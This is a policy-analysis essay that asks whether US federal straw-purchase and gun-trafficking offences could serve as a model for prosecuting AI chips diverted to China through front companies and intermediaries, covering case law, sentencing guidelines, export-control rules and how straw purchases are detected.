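# Straw purchase and trafficking law as a model for catching AI chips bought through intermediaries

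## How guns and AI chips are sold, and who may not buy them

A straw purchase is a sale in which the buyer conceals that the goods are for somebody else. The term is best known from American gun law, where the real recipient is typically someone who may not have a gun. Something very similar now happens with AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The United States restricts their export, especially to China, but some reach China anyway because a company that looks like an ordinary customer buys them and passes them on.

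A man with a felony conviction wants a pistol. He would fail the background check that a shop has to run, so he gives the money to his girlfriend, who has a clean record. She shows her driving licence, signs a form swearing that she is the actual buyer, passes the check and hands him the pistol in the car park.

In the server example, a small technology firm in Texas orders twenty servers from a reseller, each with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and says they are for a data centre it is building outside Dallas. Selling computers to a Texas company for use in Texas is not an export, so the reseller needs no export licence and ships them. But the data centre does not exist, and the firm relabels the crates, declares the contents as ordinary computer parts and sends them to a customer in China who had paid for them from the start.

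In both cases the seller may lawfully sell and the buyer looks eligible, but the goods end up with someone who is not eligible and whom the seller never meets. The girlfriend and the Texas firm are both straw purchasers. The firm may also be a front company, meaning one whose stated business or ownership hides the party it buys for. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one declared or authorised. "Intermediary" is a much broader term for any party between the maker and the real user, and most intermediaries are honest.

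American prosecutors have already applied the gun-law term "straw purchasers" to AI chip cases. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Department of Justice press release of December 2025, describes a criminal complaint alleging that a group obtained Nvidia chips through "straw purchasers and intermediaries", falsely indicating that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no licence. The charges are for smuggling and export offences, not violations of gun law.

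Using the gun offences as a model for chips is therefore an idea to test, not an established proposal. People who work on chip enforcement have looked elsewhere for precedents. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare tracing chips through shipping documents to the certification schemes that track sustainable commodities through supply chains. Gun law is worth trying as a model because buying through intermediaries is an old problem there. Congress has regulated gun buyers through sellers since 1968, and in 2022 it added separate offences of straw purchasing and trafficking.

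### The gun market

The main federal statute on the gun trade is the Gun Control Act of 1968, summarised in *Gun Control* (2024), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). A business needs a federal licence to make guns for sale, import them or deal in them. Makers and importers sell new guns to licensed dealers, often through wholesalers, and the dealers sell them to the public. The dealer checks the buyer's identity document, has the buyer complete Form 4473 (the sworn form in the example above) and runs the background check. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces these duties. States may add stricter rules, which dealers must also obey to keep their federal licence.

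Federal rules are looser after the first retail sale. An owner who is not in the business of selling guns may sell one to another resident of the same state without running a background check or keeping a record, though some states require these. The owner still may not knowingly sell to a prohibited person. If the buyer lives in another state, the sale must go through a licensed dealer in the buyer's state.

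A felon who wants a gun can have someone with a clean record, such as a girlfriend, buy it for him, or he can look for a private seller who asks no questions. ATF's list of trafficking methods, as CRS gives it, also includes unlicensed dealers, corrupt licensed dealers who sell off the books, and thieves. Stopping straw purchases would push some buyers towards these other sources.

All these routes end with prohibited persons, the several classes of people whom the Act bars from receiving or possessing guns and ammunition. CRS gives convicted felons, fugitives and unlawful drug users as examples. The statute also names, among others, people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders and people convicted of a domestic-violence misdemeanour. The bar applies to the person regardless of the type of gun or the state, so a felon may not have a pistol or a deer rifle in either Texas or Vermont.

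### The chip market

Nvidia is the dominant designer of AI chips, and AMD is its main American competitor. Neither runs its own factories, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes their chips. Most of the chips reach users inside servers.

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to buy AI chips. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build servers around the chips, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, or through distributors and resellers. There are only a few big distributors (they name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and these rarely deal with the end customer. They supply a great many resellers, which are mostly small and scattered around the world.

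A gun dealer has a licence from ATF and can lose it, but a chip reseller needs no federal licence just to operate. There is also no register of chip resellers like the one ATF keeps of gun dealers. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur may be three sales removed from Nvidia. American export law still applies to that reseller, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can follow every chip through such a chain. That would require company records from several countries, some of which have no arrangement with the United States for sharing them.

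A harder problem in copying gun law is that chips are normally bought for resale. At a gun counter, a customer buying for someone else is unusual, and the dealer has reason to ask about it. Chip distributors routinely sell to resellers, whose customers they may never hear of. A distributor such as Ingram Micro passes on the goods it buys, just as a smuggler does, so the offence has to depend on concealment or on who gets the goods, not on resale itself.

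Cloud firms make up the last part of the market. They buy chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power over a network. The customer uses the chips without taking possession of them, so a company in Beijing can train a model on servers in Malaysia without the chips entering China.

### Which chips need a licence, and for where

Export controls forbid sending certain goods to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American rules for commercial technology, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which is how a processor made in Taiwan can come under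 US law.

BIS sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia rates its H200 at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold for control at 4,800, with a lower one for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. The H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip, is far above the main threshold.

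Whether a controlled chip needs a licence then depends on where it is going and for whom. The latest changes are in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. In simplified form, the position in December 2026 is this:

| Where the chip is going, and for whom | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| A user in China or Macau: H200-class chip or weaker, exported from the United States | Yes. BIS decides case by case if the exporter meets its conditions |
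| A user in China or Macau: any stronger chip, or any controlled chip re-exported from a third country | Yes. BIS presumes denial |
| Other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) | Yes. BIS presumes denial |
| A company in any other country whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in D:5 or Macau | Yes. BIS presumes denial |
| Other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports |
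| A data centre anywhere that will supply a large amount of computing power to D:5 or Macau companies | Yes, with an exception for commercial recommender systems. BIS decides case by case |
| Most other countries, such as Germany or Japan | No, unless a restriction on the user or the use applies |

The country groups are lists in the EAR. D:1 is for national security concerns, D:4 is for missile technology, and China is in D:5. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restored older licence requirements for D:1 and D:4 and added the five named countries because of the risk of diversion. The lists change, and in July BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from D:4 to a favoured group.

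Front companies exist to get around the rule in the headquarters row. The rule dates from November 2023, but exporters had become unsure whether it still held, because BIS folded it into a broader worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 and then announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme. BIS settled the matter in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, which confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is. A seller can therefore conclude little from a delivery address in Frankfurt without knowing who owns the company there.

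### Licensed sales to China

Until recently, BIS reviewed applications to export H200s to China with a presumption of denial. President Trump announced a change in December 2025. The Wire China noted that the Justice Department made the smuggling case mentioned above public on the same day. One man in that case had already pleaded guilty to illegally exporting H100s and H200s.

BIS formalized the new policy in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's newer B300. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and that no American customer will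 wait longer as a result. An independent laboratory must test samples in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 per cent tariff there. The applicant must also list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or several other places, apparently because BIS worries that even in a licensed sale someone other than the buyer may use the chips.

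The Commerce Department approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

A Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" deliveries. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that some chips were arriving, now subject to import licences from Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*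 (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales there in the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion.

The same article repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion sales figure, which would mean $4,000 per chip, when an H200 costs several times that. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or perhaps the count is too high. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law any H200s there are already in China.

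An exporter can still apply to sell H200s to China, but the main supplier has stopped selling them there and Beijing restricts imports. There is no realistic lawful way to sell China the better chip, the B300, so a Chinese company that wants one has a strong reason to find someone to buy it for them.

### Barred people and barred destinations

The two systems differ most in what makes a recipient ineligible. Gun law mostly bars categories of people, while chip controls depend on the destination, where the company is headquartered, the end user and the end use. A recipient's eligibility for chips can change when any one of these changes.

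The Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, for example, even though the company is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. BIS would have presumed denial if a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore had applied for the same chips, or if Tencent had applied for them in China a few months earlier. A felon, by contrast, can't apply for a licence to buy a particular pistol, and no rule exempts slightly older models.

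The two systems overlap somewhat. Gun law also depends partly on geography, as in the rules on sales across state lines, and partly on intended use. For example, the 2022 straw-purchase offence also covers buying for a person with a clean record who plans to commit a felony with the gun. Export law has the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that need a licence for specified goods. This list is the closest equivalent in chip controls to gun law's class of prohibited persons.

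Screening a chip buyer is still only loosely similar to a gun dealer's background check, which looks for facts that already exist, such as a conviction in a court record. A chip seller has to find out who really owns the customer, then predict where the servers will be in a year and who will be using them. No database holds the answers to those predictions. Ownership is easy to hide, because a company on the Entity List can have someone register a new firm with a clean name and no history to check, whereas a felon still has his conviction when he tries another shop.

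## The federal offences of straw purchasing and gun trafficking

Under US federal law, it has been a crime since 1968 to lie to a licensed dealer to buy a gun. Since 2022 it has also been a crime to buy a gun for someone barred from having one, even if nobody lies.

### Lying to the dealer

Two provisions of Title 18 of the U.S. Code create the older offences. Section 922(a)(6) covers knowingly making a false statement to a licensed dealer when acquiring or trying to acquire a gun, if the statement is meant or likely to deceive the dealer about a fact "material to the lawfulness of the sale". CRS gives the maximum sentence as ten years. Section 924(a)(1)(A) covers any knowingly false statement, material or not, about information the dealer must keep on record, and has a maximum sentence of five years.

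In a straw purchase, the false statement is usually the customer's answer to one question on Form 4473, which asks whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer" of the gun. A warning beside the question explains that someone acquiring the gun on behalf of another person is not the actual buyer, and that the dealer cannot transfer the gun to them. In an example the instructions have used, Mr Smith asks Mr Jones to buy him a gun and gives him the money, so Mr Jones must answer "no". The customer also signs a statement acknowledging that a false answer to this question is a felony, so a straw purchaser can't easily claim not to have known. After the 2022 Act, ATF added a question about whether the customer intends to pass the gun to someone who is prohibited from having one or who will use it to commit a felony.

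The Gun Control Act did not mention straw purchasers, and for many years the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a false "yes" broke § 922(a)(6) when the real recipient could have bought the gun himself. The Supreme Court settled the question in 2014.

### Abramski v. United States

Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock 19 pistol for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. Alvarez sent him a cheque for $400 with "Glock 19 handgun" on the memo line. Two days later Abramski went to a licensed dealer, ticked "yes" to the question of whether he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and took the pistol. He then transferred it at a licensed dealership to Alvarez, who lived in another state, and got a receipt.

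Federal agents found the receipt while searching Abramski's home in connection with a different crime. The government never argued that either man was barred from having a gun. Abramski pleaded guilty to both false-statement offences but kept his right to appeal. The trial judge sentenced him to five years' probation.

Abramski's main argument was that his lie could not be material because the sale would still have been lawful if he had told the truth. The Act obliges a dealer to check the "person" who is buying, and Abramski said he was that person because he was the one at the counter. Five of the nine justices disagreed. In *Abramski v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan (2014) argued that his reading would undermine the dealer's duties. The dealer has to check the buyer's identity and background, meet the buyer face to face, and record a name, age and address. On Abramski's reading,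 a felon could avoid all of this by sending a friend. The dealer's records would also be nearly useless, because police tracing a gun from a crime scene would reach a friend or a hired stranger. In one earlier case, the straw purchaser had known his customer only as "El Mano". Kagan concluded that the "person" is whoever is paying for the gun and is meant to end up with it.

Abramski also argued, more narrowly, that his lie did no harm because Alvarez would have passed the check. Kagan replied that an honest answer would still have stopped the sale, since the dealer had not met Alvarez, seen his identity document or checked his background. She compared the case to an eligible customer buying under a false name. Accepting Abramski's argument would also have left the straw purchaser to judge whether the recipient was eligible, without access to the background-check database. And some eligible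 people want guns that nobody can trace to them, such as a man Kagan cited who could legally own guns but had used straw purchasers to build an arsenal for an attack on the federal government.

The Supreme Court's dissenting opinion (2014), written by Justice Antonin Scalia for himself and three others, argues that in ordinary English a shop sells to the person who comes in, pays and leaves with the goods. If Scalia gave his son $10 to buy milk and eggs, nobody would say that the shop had sold them to Scalia. The government also treated the customer at the counter as the real buyer in several similar situations. A customer could buy a gun as a gift, even one the recipient had asked for, or buy it intending to resell it immediately. A raffle organiser could buy a gun as the prize and hand it to the winner without any check. Scalia argued that a statute with so many gaps might well leave out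 purchases made for someone else too, perhaps because some members of Congress would only vote for a law that let buyers use an agent.

ATF's past positions supported Scalia's view. The agency originally held that a dealer could sell to an agent even if the agent was buying for an ineligible person. By 1979 it objected only when the recipient was ineligible, and it adopted its current position in the 1990s. Kagan thought this history irrelevant because courts, not agencies, interpret criminal statutes. Scalia did not decide whether the lie would be material if the customer meant to pass the gun to a prohibited person, so even his dissent did not rule out prosecuting the typical straw purchaser.

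Kagan's argument about what the checks are for seems the stronger one, but the distinction she draws is fine. A man who buys a pistol with his own money, hoping to sell it to his neighbour the next day, is the actual buyer, but he is a straw purchaser if he has arranged the sale beforehand and pays with the neighbour's cheque, even though the pistol reaches the same neighbour either way. This test would be awkward to copy for AI chips because an honest reseller may well have a customer and a deposit lined up before placing an order, which would make the customer the actual buyer. A chip declaration would have to let the reseller name the customer as the actual buyer.

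### The complaint about paperwork

The *Abramski* decision made the false-statement offence broad, but it did not address the complaint, recorded by CRS, that gun trafficking cases were being prosecuted as mere paperwork violations, too minor to deter anyone. The maximum sentence of ten years is long for a paperwork offence. Abramski received only probation, but that is weak evidence of leniency, because the uncle he bought the pistol for was allowed to have it.

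Still, the critics had a point, because the crime is deceiving a dealer, and the maximum sentence is the same whether the gun goes to an uncle or a gang. A straw purchaser who buys from a private seller fills in no form, so there is no lie to punish. The person who sent the straw purchaser signs nothing either. In a 2013 report, a Senate committee complained that no federal statute specifically prohibited straw purchasing or gun trafficking, so prosecutors had to look for another gun offence that fitted the facts.

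The gap was narrower than it sounds. Section 922(d) prohibits selling or giving a gun to someone the seller knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is a prohibited person. Congress extended it from dealers to private individuals in 1986, and before 2022 a violation carried up to ten years in prison. A woman who bought a pistol for a boyfriend she knew to be a felon already committed a serious crime when she gave it to him. But as Kagan noted, § 922(d) does not help in the many cases where the straw purchaser does not know that the recipient is ineligible.

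### Buying for the wrong person: § 932

Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act in June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The Act added three sections to the gun laws. The new offence of straw purchasing is § 932, set out in the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023). Apart from a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which is what gives Congress its power here, prosecutors have to prove that:

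- the defendant knowingly purchased a gun, or conspired to purchase one;
- the purchase was for another person, on that person's behalf, or at that person's request or demand; and
- the defendant knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the other person was on the § 922(d) list of people to whom nobody may supply a gun, or intended to use, carry, possess or sell it in furtherance of a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking, or intended to pass it to somebody of either description.

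"Felony" here means any federal or state offence that carries more than a year in prison.

Section 932 does not require a false statement. It therefore covers purchases from private sellers, where there is no Form 4473, as Justice Department lawyer Carl Alexandre points out in the *Firearms* issue of the Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice (2024). He advises prosecutors that they can charge it alongside both false-statement offences, because each of the three requires proof of something the others do not. In 2023 a federal trial court in Georgia took a similar view, describing § 932 as aimed at "additional conduct" beyond the lie.

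The section does not cover attempts. If a suspicious dealer refuses the sale, the straw purchaser has not purchased anything. Prosecutors would then need to prove a conspiracy with the real buyer or charge the lie on the form under § 922(a)(6), which does cover attempted acquisitions.

Section 932 can also apply to longer chains of buyers. Suppose Ann buys a pistol for Bob, who means to sell it to Carl, a felon. Ann is guilty if she knows this or has reasonable cause to believe it. The Act also added to the § 922(d) list anyone who intends to pass a gun to a person already on it. Together, the two provisions seem to cover a chain with one more sale, in which Carl has a clean record but means to sell the pistol to Dave, a felon. Each extra step makes it harder to prove that Ann had reason to know where the pistol was going. Prosecutors would have the same trouble with a chip distributor several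 sales away from the final user.

The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the defendant knew or had reasonable cause to believe that someone would use the gun to commit a felony, an act of terrorism or a drug trafficking crime. ATF's public web page *Don't Lie for the Other Guy* is slightly inaccurate in stating that the higher maximum applies when the weapon "is used" in such a crime. The statute depends on what the buyer knew or had reason to believe at the time, so a robbery the buyer had no reason to expect does not raise the maximum to 25 years. If the buyer did expect a robbery, the higher maximum applies even if the police seize the gun before it happens.

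A prosecutor could argue that the higher maximum, which covers guns bought for use in a felony, applies to almost any purchase for a felon, because a felon commits a felony simply by possessing a gun. Congress presumably meant a further crime, such as a robbery, since otherwise the 15-year maximum would rarely apply.

### Handing over and receiving: § 933

Section 933, "trafficking in firearms", prohibits shipping, transporting, transferring or otherwise disposing of a gun to another person, or causing one to be transported, if the defendant knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient would commit a felony by using, carrying or possessing a gun. It does not require a trafficking business, a profit or more than one gun. A recipient who knows or has reasonable cause to believe that receiving the gun would be a felony also commits the offence. Unlike § 932, the section covers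 attempts as well as conspiracies. The maximum sentence is 15 years in every case. Section 933 does not contain the 25-year penalty for gang-related trafficking that Alexandre's article mentions.

A woman who buys a pistol and gives it to her boyfriend, a felon, can now break four federal provisions. She breaks §§ 922(a)(6) and 924(a)(1)(A) by lying on the purchase form. If she knows or has reasonable cause to believe that he is a felon, she also breaks § 932 by buying the pistol and § 933 by giving it to him. He breaks § 933 by taking it, and both have also conspired to make the purchase.

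An early case from Des Moines, Iowa, followed this pattern. In the summer of 2022, Marissa Morgan bought pistols from three dealers in less than a month for Dontavius Sharkey, a gang member with a felony conviction, and said each time that she was the actual buyer. Sharkey converted one of the pistols into a machine gun. Morgan was convicted of straw purchasing. Sharkey, who had bought nothing himself, was convicted of conspiring to make a straw purchase and of possessing the machine gun, and the court sentenced him to at least 30 years in prison. The case suggests that § 932 can be used against the person for whom a gun is bought as well as the person who buys it, although part of Sharkey's sentence must be due to the machine gun.

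Prosecutors in Texas charged the first defendant under § 933, Said Hernandez, less than a month after the Act became law. Hernandez had bought eight guns in two days, some at a gun show, and officers stopped him on the way to Mexico. He eventually admitted to trafficking more than 100 guns and was sentenced to 80 months in prison.

### Forfeiture, wiretaps and smuggling abroad

Under 18 U.S.C. § 934, anyone convicted of straw purchasing or trafficking must forfeit the proceeds and any property used or intended to be used to commit the crime, such as a car. This is more accurately called criminal forfeiture because it follows from a conviction and is part of the sentence, although the Congressional Research Service calls it civil forfeiture.

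The court may also impose a fine of up to twice the gross profits or other proceeds, if that is more than the ordinary maximum. ATF gives that maximum as $250,000, so the doubling matters only when the proceeds exceed $125,000. It would not affect someone who earned $200 for buying a pistol, but it could keep a large smuggling ring from treating the fine as an ordinary business cost.

The Act also connects the new offences to laws that prosecutors use against organised crime:

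- **Wiretaps.** Judges could already authorise wiretaps to investigate offences under §§ 922 and 924, and can now do so for §§ 932 and 933.
- **Racketeering.** Both new offences now count as racketeering activity. Prosecutors can charge the members of a criminal organisation together, in one trial, with maximum sentences of 20 years or in some cases life.
- **Money laundering.** The proceeds of straw purchasing and trafficking now count as criminal proceeds under the money-laundering statute.

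These powers mainly help investigators get from a straw purchaser to the organisers. The Act limits their ability to let guns through to see who collects them. It bars the Justice Department from helping to transfer a working gun to someone it has reason to believe is a drug cartel's agent, unless officers continuously monitor or control the gun. The Act also states that its trafficking provisions do not allow a federal register of guns, gun owners or gun sales.

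Congress rewrote § 924(k) to cover guns leaving the country as well as guns coming in. The section now sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for smuggling or knowingly taking a gun out of the United States in order to commit or promote drug trafficking or certain other serious crimes. The conduct abroad must be conduct that would be one of those crimes if it happened in the United States. A related change to § 924(h) covers anyone who transfers or receives a gun knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to violate one of several named statutes. One of these is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is also the main legal basis for BIS's controls on AI chips.

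### What sentences the guidelines recommend

Few defendants receive sentences near the statutory maximum. Federal judges start from guidelines written by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which assign each crime an offence level and then add or subtract levels for the circumstances. A table converts the total and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended sentencing range. The judge must consider the range but need not follow it.

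The 2022 Act directed the Commission to raise the offence levels for straw purchasing and trafficking, and to recommend higher levels still for members of gangs and cartels. For straw purchasers with little criminal record, the Act directed it to consider sentences that would deter but also reflect their role and any coercion or domestic violence they had suffered. That concern was realistic, because ATF lists pressure from partners and relatives, threats, addiction and debt among the reasons people buy guns for others, and says that many do not know it is illegal.

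The new sentencing guidelines took effect in November 2023. Dineen Baker, an ATF lawyer, explains them in the Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice. An offence under § 932 or § 933 normally starts at offence level 14, or at 20 if the defendant has a prior conviction for a violent felony or a serious drug offence. Supplying one gun to someone the defendant had reason to believe was a prohibited person adds two levels. Supplying two or more guns adds five levels if the defendant had reason to believe that the recipient had a record of violence or drug dealing, was serving a criminal sentence, or meant to use or dispose of the guns unlawfully. Taking part in a group of at least five people, knowing that crime is one of its main purposes, adds another two levels.

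A woman with no criminal record who buys two pistols for a man she knows has a conviction for armed robbery would have an offence level of 14 + 5 = 19. The sentencing table recommends 30 to 37 months for that level, and a guilty plea would normally reduce it. This is much more than probation but far below the 15-year maximum, which is more useful as a public warning than for predicting her sentence.

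### Four test cases

The table shows how these offences apply to some borderline purchases, assuming that the gun comes from a licensed dealer.

| Case | False statement to the dealer | Straw purchasing (§ 932) | Trafficking (§ 933) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine gift to an eligible person with no criminal plans | No | No | No |
| A purchase with the recipient's money, for an eligible person with no criminal plans | Yes | No | No |
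| A buyer who suspects that the recipient is a felon but does not ask | Yes | Yes, if there was reasonable cause to believe it | Yes, on the same condition, once the gun changes hands |
| A middleman who arranges a purchase for a felon but never touches the gun | Only as an accomplice or conspirator | Yes, as a conspirator | Yes, as a conspirator or for causing the gun's transport |

A father who buys a shotgun with his own money as a gift for his adult daughter is the actual buyer according to the form's instructions, so he can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about whether he is the actual buyer. This exception for gifts comes from the form. Section 932 has no such exception and does not require any payment, but the father does not violate it because his daughter may legally have a gun and plans no crime with it. If he knew that she was a felon, the fact that the gun was a gift would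 be no defence.

**The eligible recipient.** This was the situation in *Abramski*, and the 2022 Act did not change the result. Abramski would not be guilty under § 932, because his uncle was eligible and, as far as anyone alleged, law-abiding. He would still be guilty of lying to the dealer, which still carries a maximum of ten years. If he had bought the pistol from a private seller in his own state, he would not have had to fill in the form he lied on. The older offence thus protects the dealer's checks even when no prohibited person gets a gun, while the newer ones apply only when the recipient is barred from having a gun or has unlawful plans for it.

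Suppose that a man offers an acquaintance $200 to buy him a pistol, does not say why he isn't buying it himself, and waits round the corner from the shop. She suspects that he has a criminal record but prefers not to find out. Her suspicions are irrelevant to the false-statement offences, because she knows that she is not the actual buyer. Her liability under §§ 932 and 933 depends on whether she had "reasonable cause to believe" that he was a prohibited person.

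That standard requires less than actual knowledge. Kagan paraphrased the same words in § 922(d) as covering a seller who "knows or reasonably should know" that the recipient is ineligible. Her paraphrase did not decide the case, but it suggests that the test is what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts the buyer had. The fee and the waiting round the corner would count against her, and a text message mentioning his probation officer would probably be decisive. According to Baker, prosecutors prove a defendant's state of mind from interviews, phones, social media and conversations with undercover agents and informants.

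However, neither section requires the buyer to make inquiries. She can be penalised for ignoring obvious warning signs, but if the man had given her a plausible story and nothing contradicted it, failing to investigate him would not by itself make her guilty. A dealer, by contrast, has to run the background check however respectable the customer looks.

A broker working for a felon finds a buyer with a clean record, tells her which pistol to buy and sends her the felon's money, all by phone. He has made no statement to the dealer, so before 2022 prosecutors would have had to charge him as her accomplice or with conspiracy. Section 932 now covers him if he conspired to buy the gun knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that it was for a felon. He may also have "caused" its transport under § 933. Prosecutors still have to prove an agreement and his state of mind. A broker who honestly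 and reasonably believes that everyone involved is eligible commits neither of the new offences.

The middleman is probably the most relevant of the four to AI chips, because an organiser can set up a company, order the chips and direct the shipment without ever being in the same country as the goods.

### Challenges in court

Some early disputes were about how to write the charges. Section 933 has separate paragraphs for supplying a gun, receiving one, and attempting or conspiring to do either. In April 2024 a federal trial court in Tennessee held that supplying and receiving are different crimes, which a prosecutor should not combine in a single count. Alexandre warns that § 932 may have a similar problem, because it covers both purchasing a gun and conspiring to purchase one. Prosecutors can avoid these difficulties by using separate counts.

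The Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, is a more serious matter. In 2022, two days before the Act became law, the Supreme Court ruled in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that modern gun laws must be consistent with the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Two years later, in *United States v. Rahimi*, it upheld the ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders by eight votes to one. Joshua Handell, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote in the same journal issue in December 2024 that harder questions remained, including whether the ban on possession by all felons is valid.

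The answer directly affects the trafficking offence, because § 933 applies only if the recipient's use, carrying or possession of a gun would be a felony. If a court found that the government could not constitutionally disarm a particular recipient, the supplier could argue that there had been no trafficking. The false-statement offences seem less open to challenge because they concern honesty in commercial gun sales, and in *Bruen* Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed conditions on commercial sales among the measures that the Constitution still allows. These Second Amendment questions do not arise for chip controls.

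### How often prosecutors have used the 2022 offences

Prosecutors brought few cases at first. In early 2023 the National Criminal Justice Association repeated a *USA Today* count of 31 people charged in 17 cases. By February 2024, CRS reported 250 defendants, of whom 80 faced straw-purchasing charges. CRS dates that count from 31 October 2023, apparently by mistake, since the first prosecution under the Act was in the summer of 2022. On 11 June 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had charged more than 500 defendants, and later that month it put the total at 525 defendants in 280 cases.

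Fewer than a third of the defendants in the February 2024 count faced straw-purchasing charges. More of the cases may have involved straw purchasing, because prosecutors can charge the same scheme as trafficking once the gun changes hands, and the trafficking offence, § 933, also covers the recipient and failed attempts.

The June figures average fewer than two defendants per case. Some cases were large. *Two Years of the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act* (2024), from the campaign group Giffords, describes an alleged eight-member ring that obtained more than 100 guns for a Mexican cartel, partly by sending straw purchasers to licensed dealers. But with an average that low, a typical case must have involved only one or two people. Either most gun trafficking is on that scale, or prosecutors were usually catching the buyer and perhaps one other person, but not the rest of the network.

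The "more than 500 prosecutions" in the headline of the department's announcement refers to people charged, not people convicted. NCJA notes that defendants often plead guilty to a lesser offence than trafficking or straw purchasing. Some people charged under the new sections will therefore be convicted under the old ones, including the paperwork offences that Congress had meant to improve on.

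## How gun straw purchases are detected

A background check cannot catch a straw purchase because it covers only the person at the counter, and whoever sends a straw purchaser picks someone who will pass. The dealer submits the customer's details to the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System, or to a state agency that runs the search. ATF's *Revising Firearms Transaction Record* (2026), a proposed rule on Form 4473, states that 91 per cent of checks from 2022 to 2024 received an instant reply. If the real buyer sends a girlfriend with a clean record, she will probably be approved within minutes, and the approval will be correct because she can legally own a gun.

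As CRS notes, a straw purchase becomes apparent only when the gun later passes to a prohibited person. Investigators therefore depend on someone noticing that a sale looks odd, or on the gun being found with a person who is barred from having it.

### What a dealer can notice

The dealer is the only party officially checking a gun sale who sees the customer. ATF tells shop staff to watch for customers who are reluctant to undergo the background check, know little about the gun they are buying, or are on the phone during the purchase. Since 2000 it has run a campaign with the gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, that supplies shops with warning posters and training material. Dealers who suspect a straw purchase can refuse to sell.

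Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A woman buying her first pistol may know nothing about pistols and call her brother for advice. If a dealer turns away a straw purchaser, she can prepare more convincing answers and try another shop.

Giffords cites a national survey in which more than two thirds of dealers reported at least one attempted straw purchase in the previous year, and an estimate of more than 30,000 attempts a year nationwide. Dealers can only report the attempts they recognise, so the real number is presumably higher. Giffords also cites an investigation in which one in five sellers agreed to sell to people who said they were buying for someone else. In a telephone survey, half of the dealers seemed willing to make a sale of doubtful legality, though they may not do in person what they say on the phone.

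Careless dealers run a fairly small risk of being caught and losing their licences. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that ATF audits only 12 to 40 per cent of dealers in any five-year period, and that most dealers it catches breaking the law keep their licences.

Few gun trafficking investigations start with a dealer's tip. ATF's *Case Initiation*, part of a four-volume national assessment of gun trafficking that the agency began publishing in 2022, covers 9,708 closed trafficking investigations that agents opened between 2017 and 2021. Agents credited a dealer's report in 609 of them, or about 6 per cent, and 245 of those were in the Southwest. The count understates what dealers contribute, because it leaves out sales they refused without telling anyone.

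Dealers may soon find it harder to detect straw purchases. In April, ATF (2026) announced 34 notices to reduce the burden of gun regulation. The package includes a shorter Form 4473, which drops several questions that help to stop straw purchases, according to *ATF Rules Reflect an Agency Captured by the Gun Industry* by The Smoking Gun, a website critical of the industry. Another proposal would make it easier to sell to customers in the same state who never come to the shop, the website reports in *ATF Announces Over 30 Rules to Deregulate the Gun Industry*. That seems the more serious change for straw purchasing, since a dealer who never sees the customer cannot notice somebody coaching the customer.

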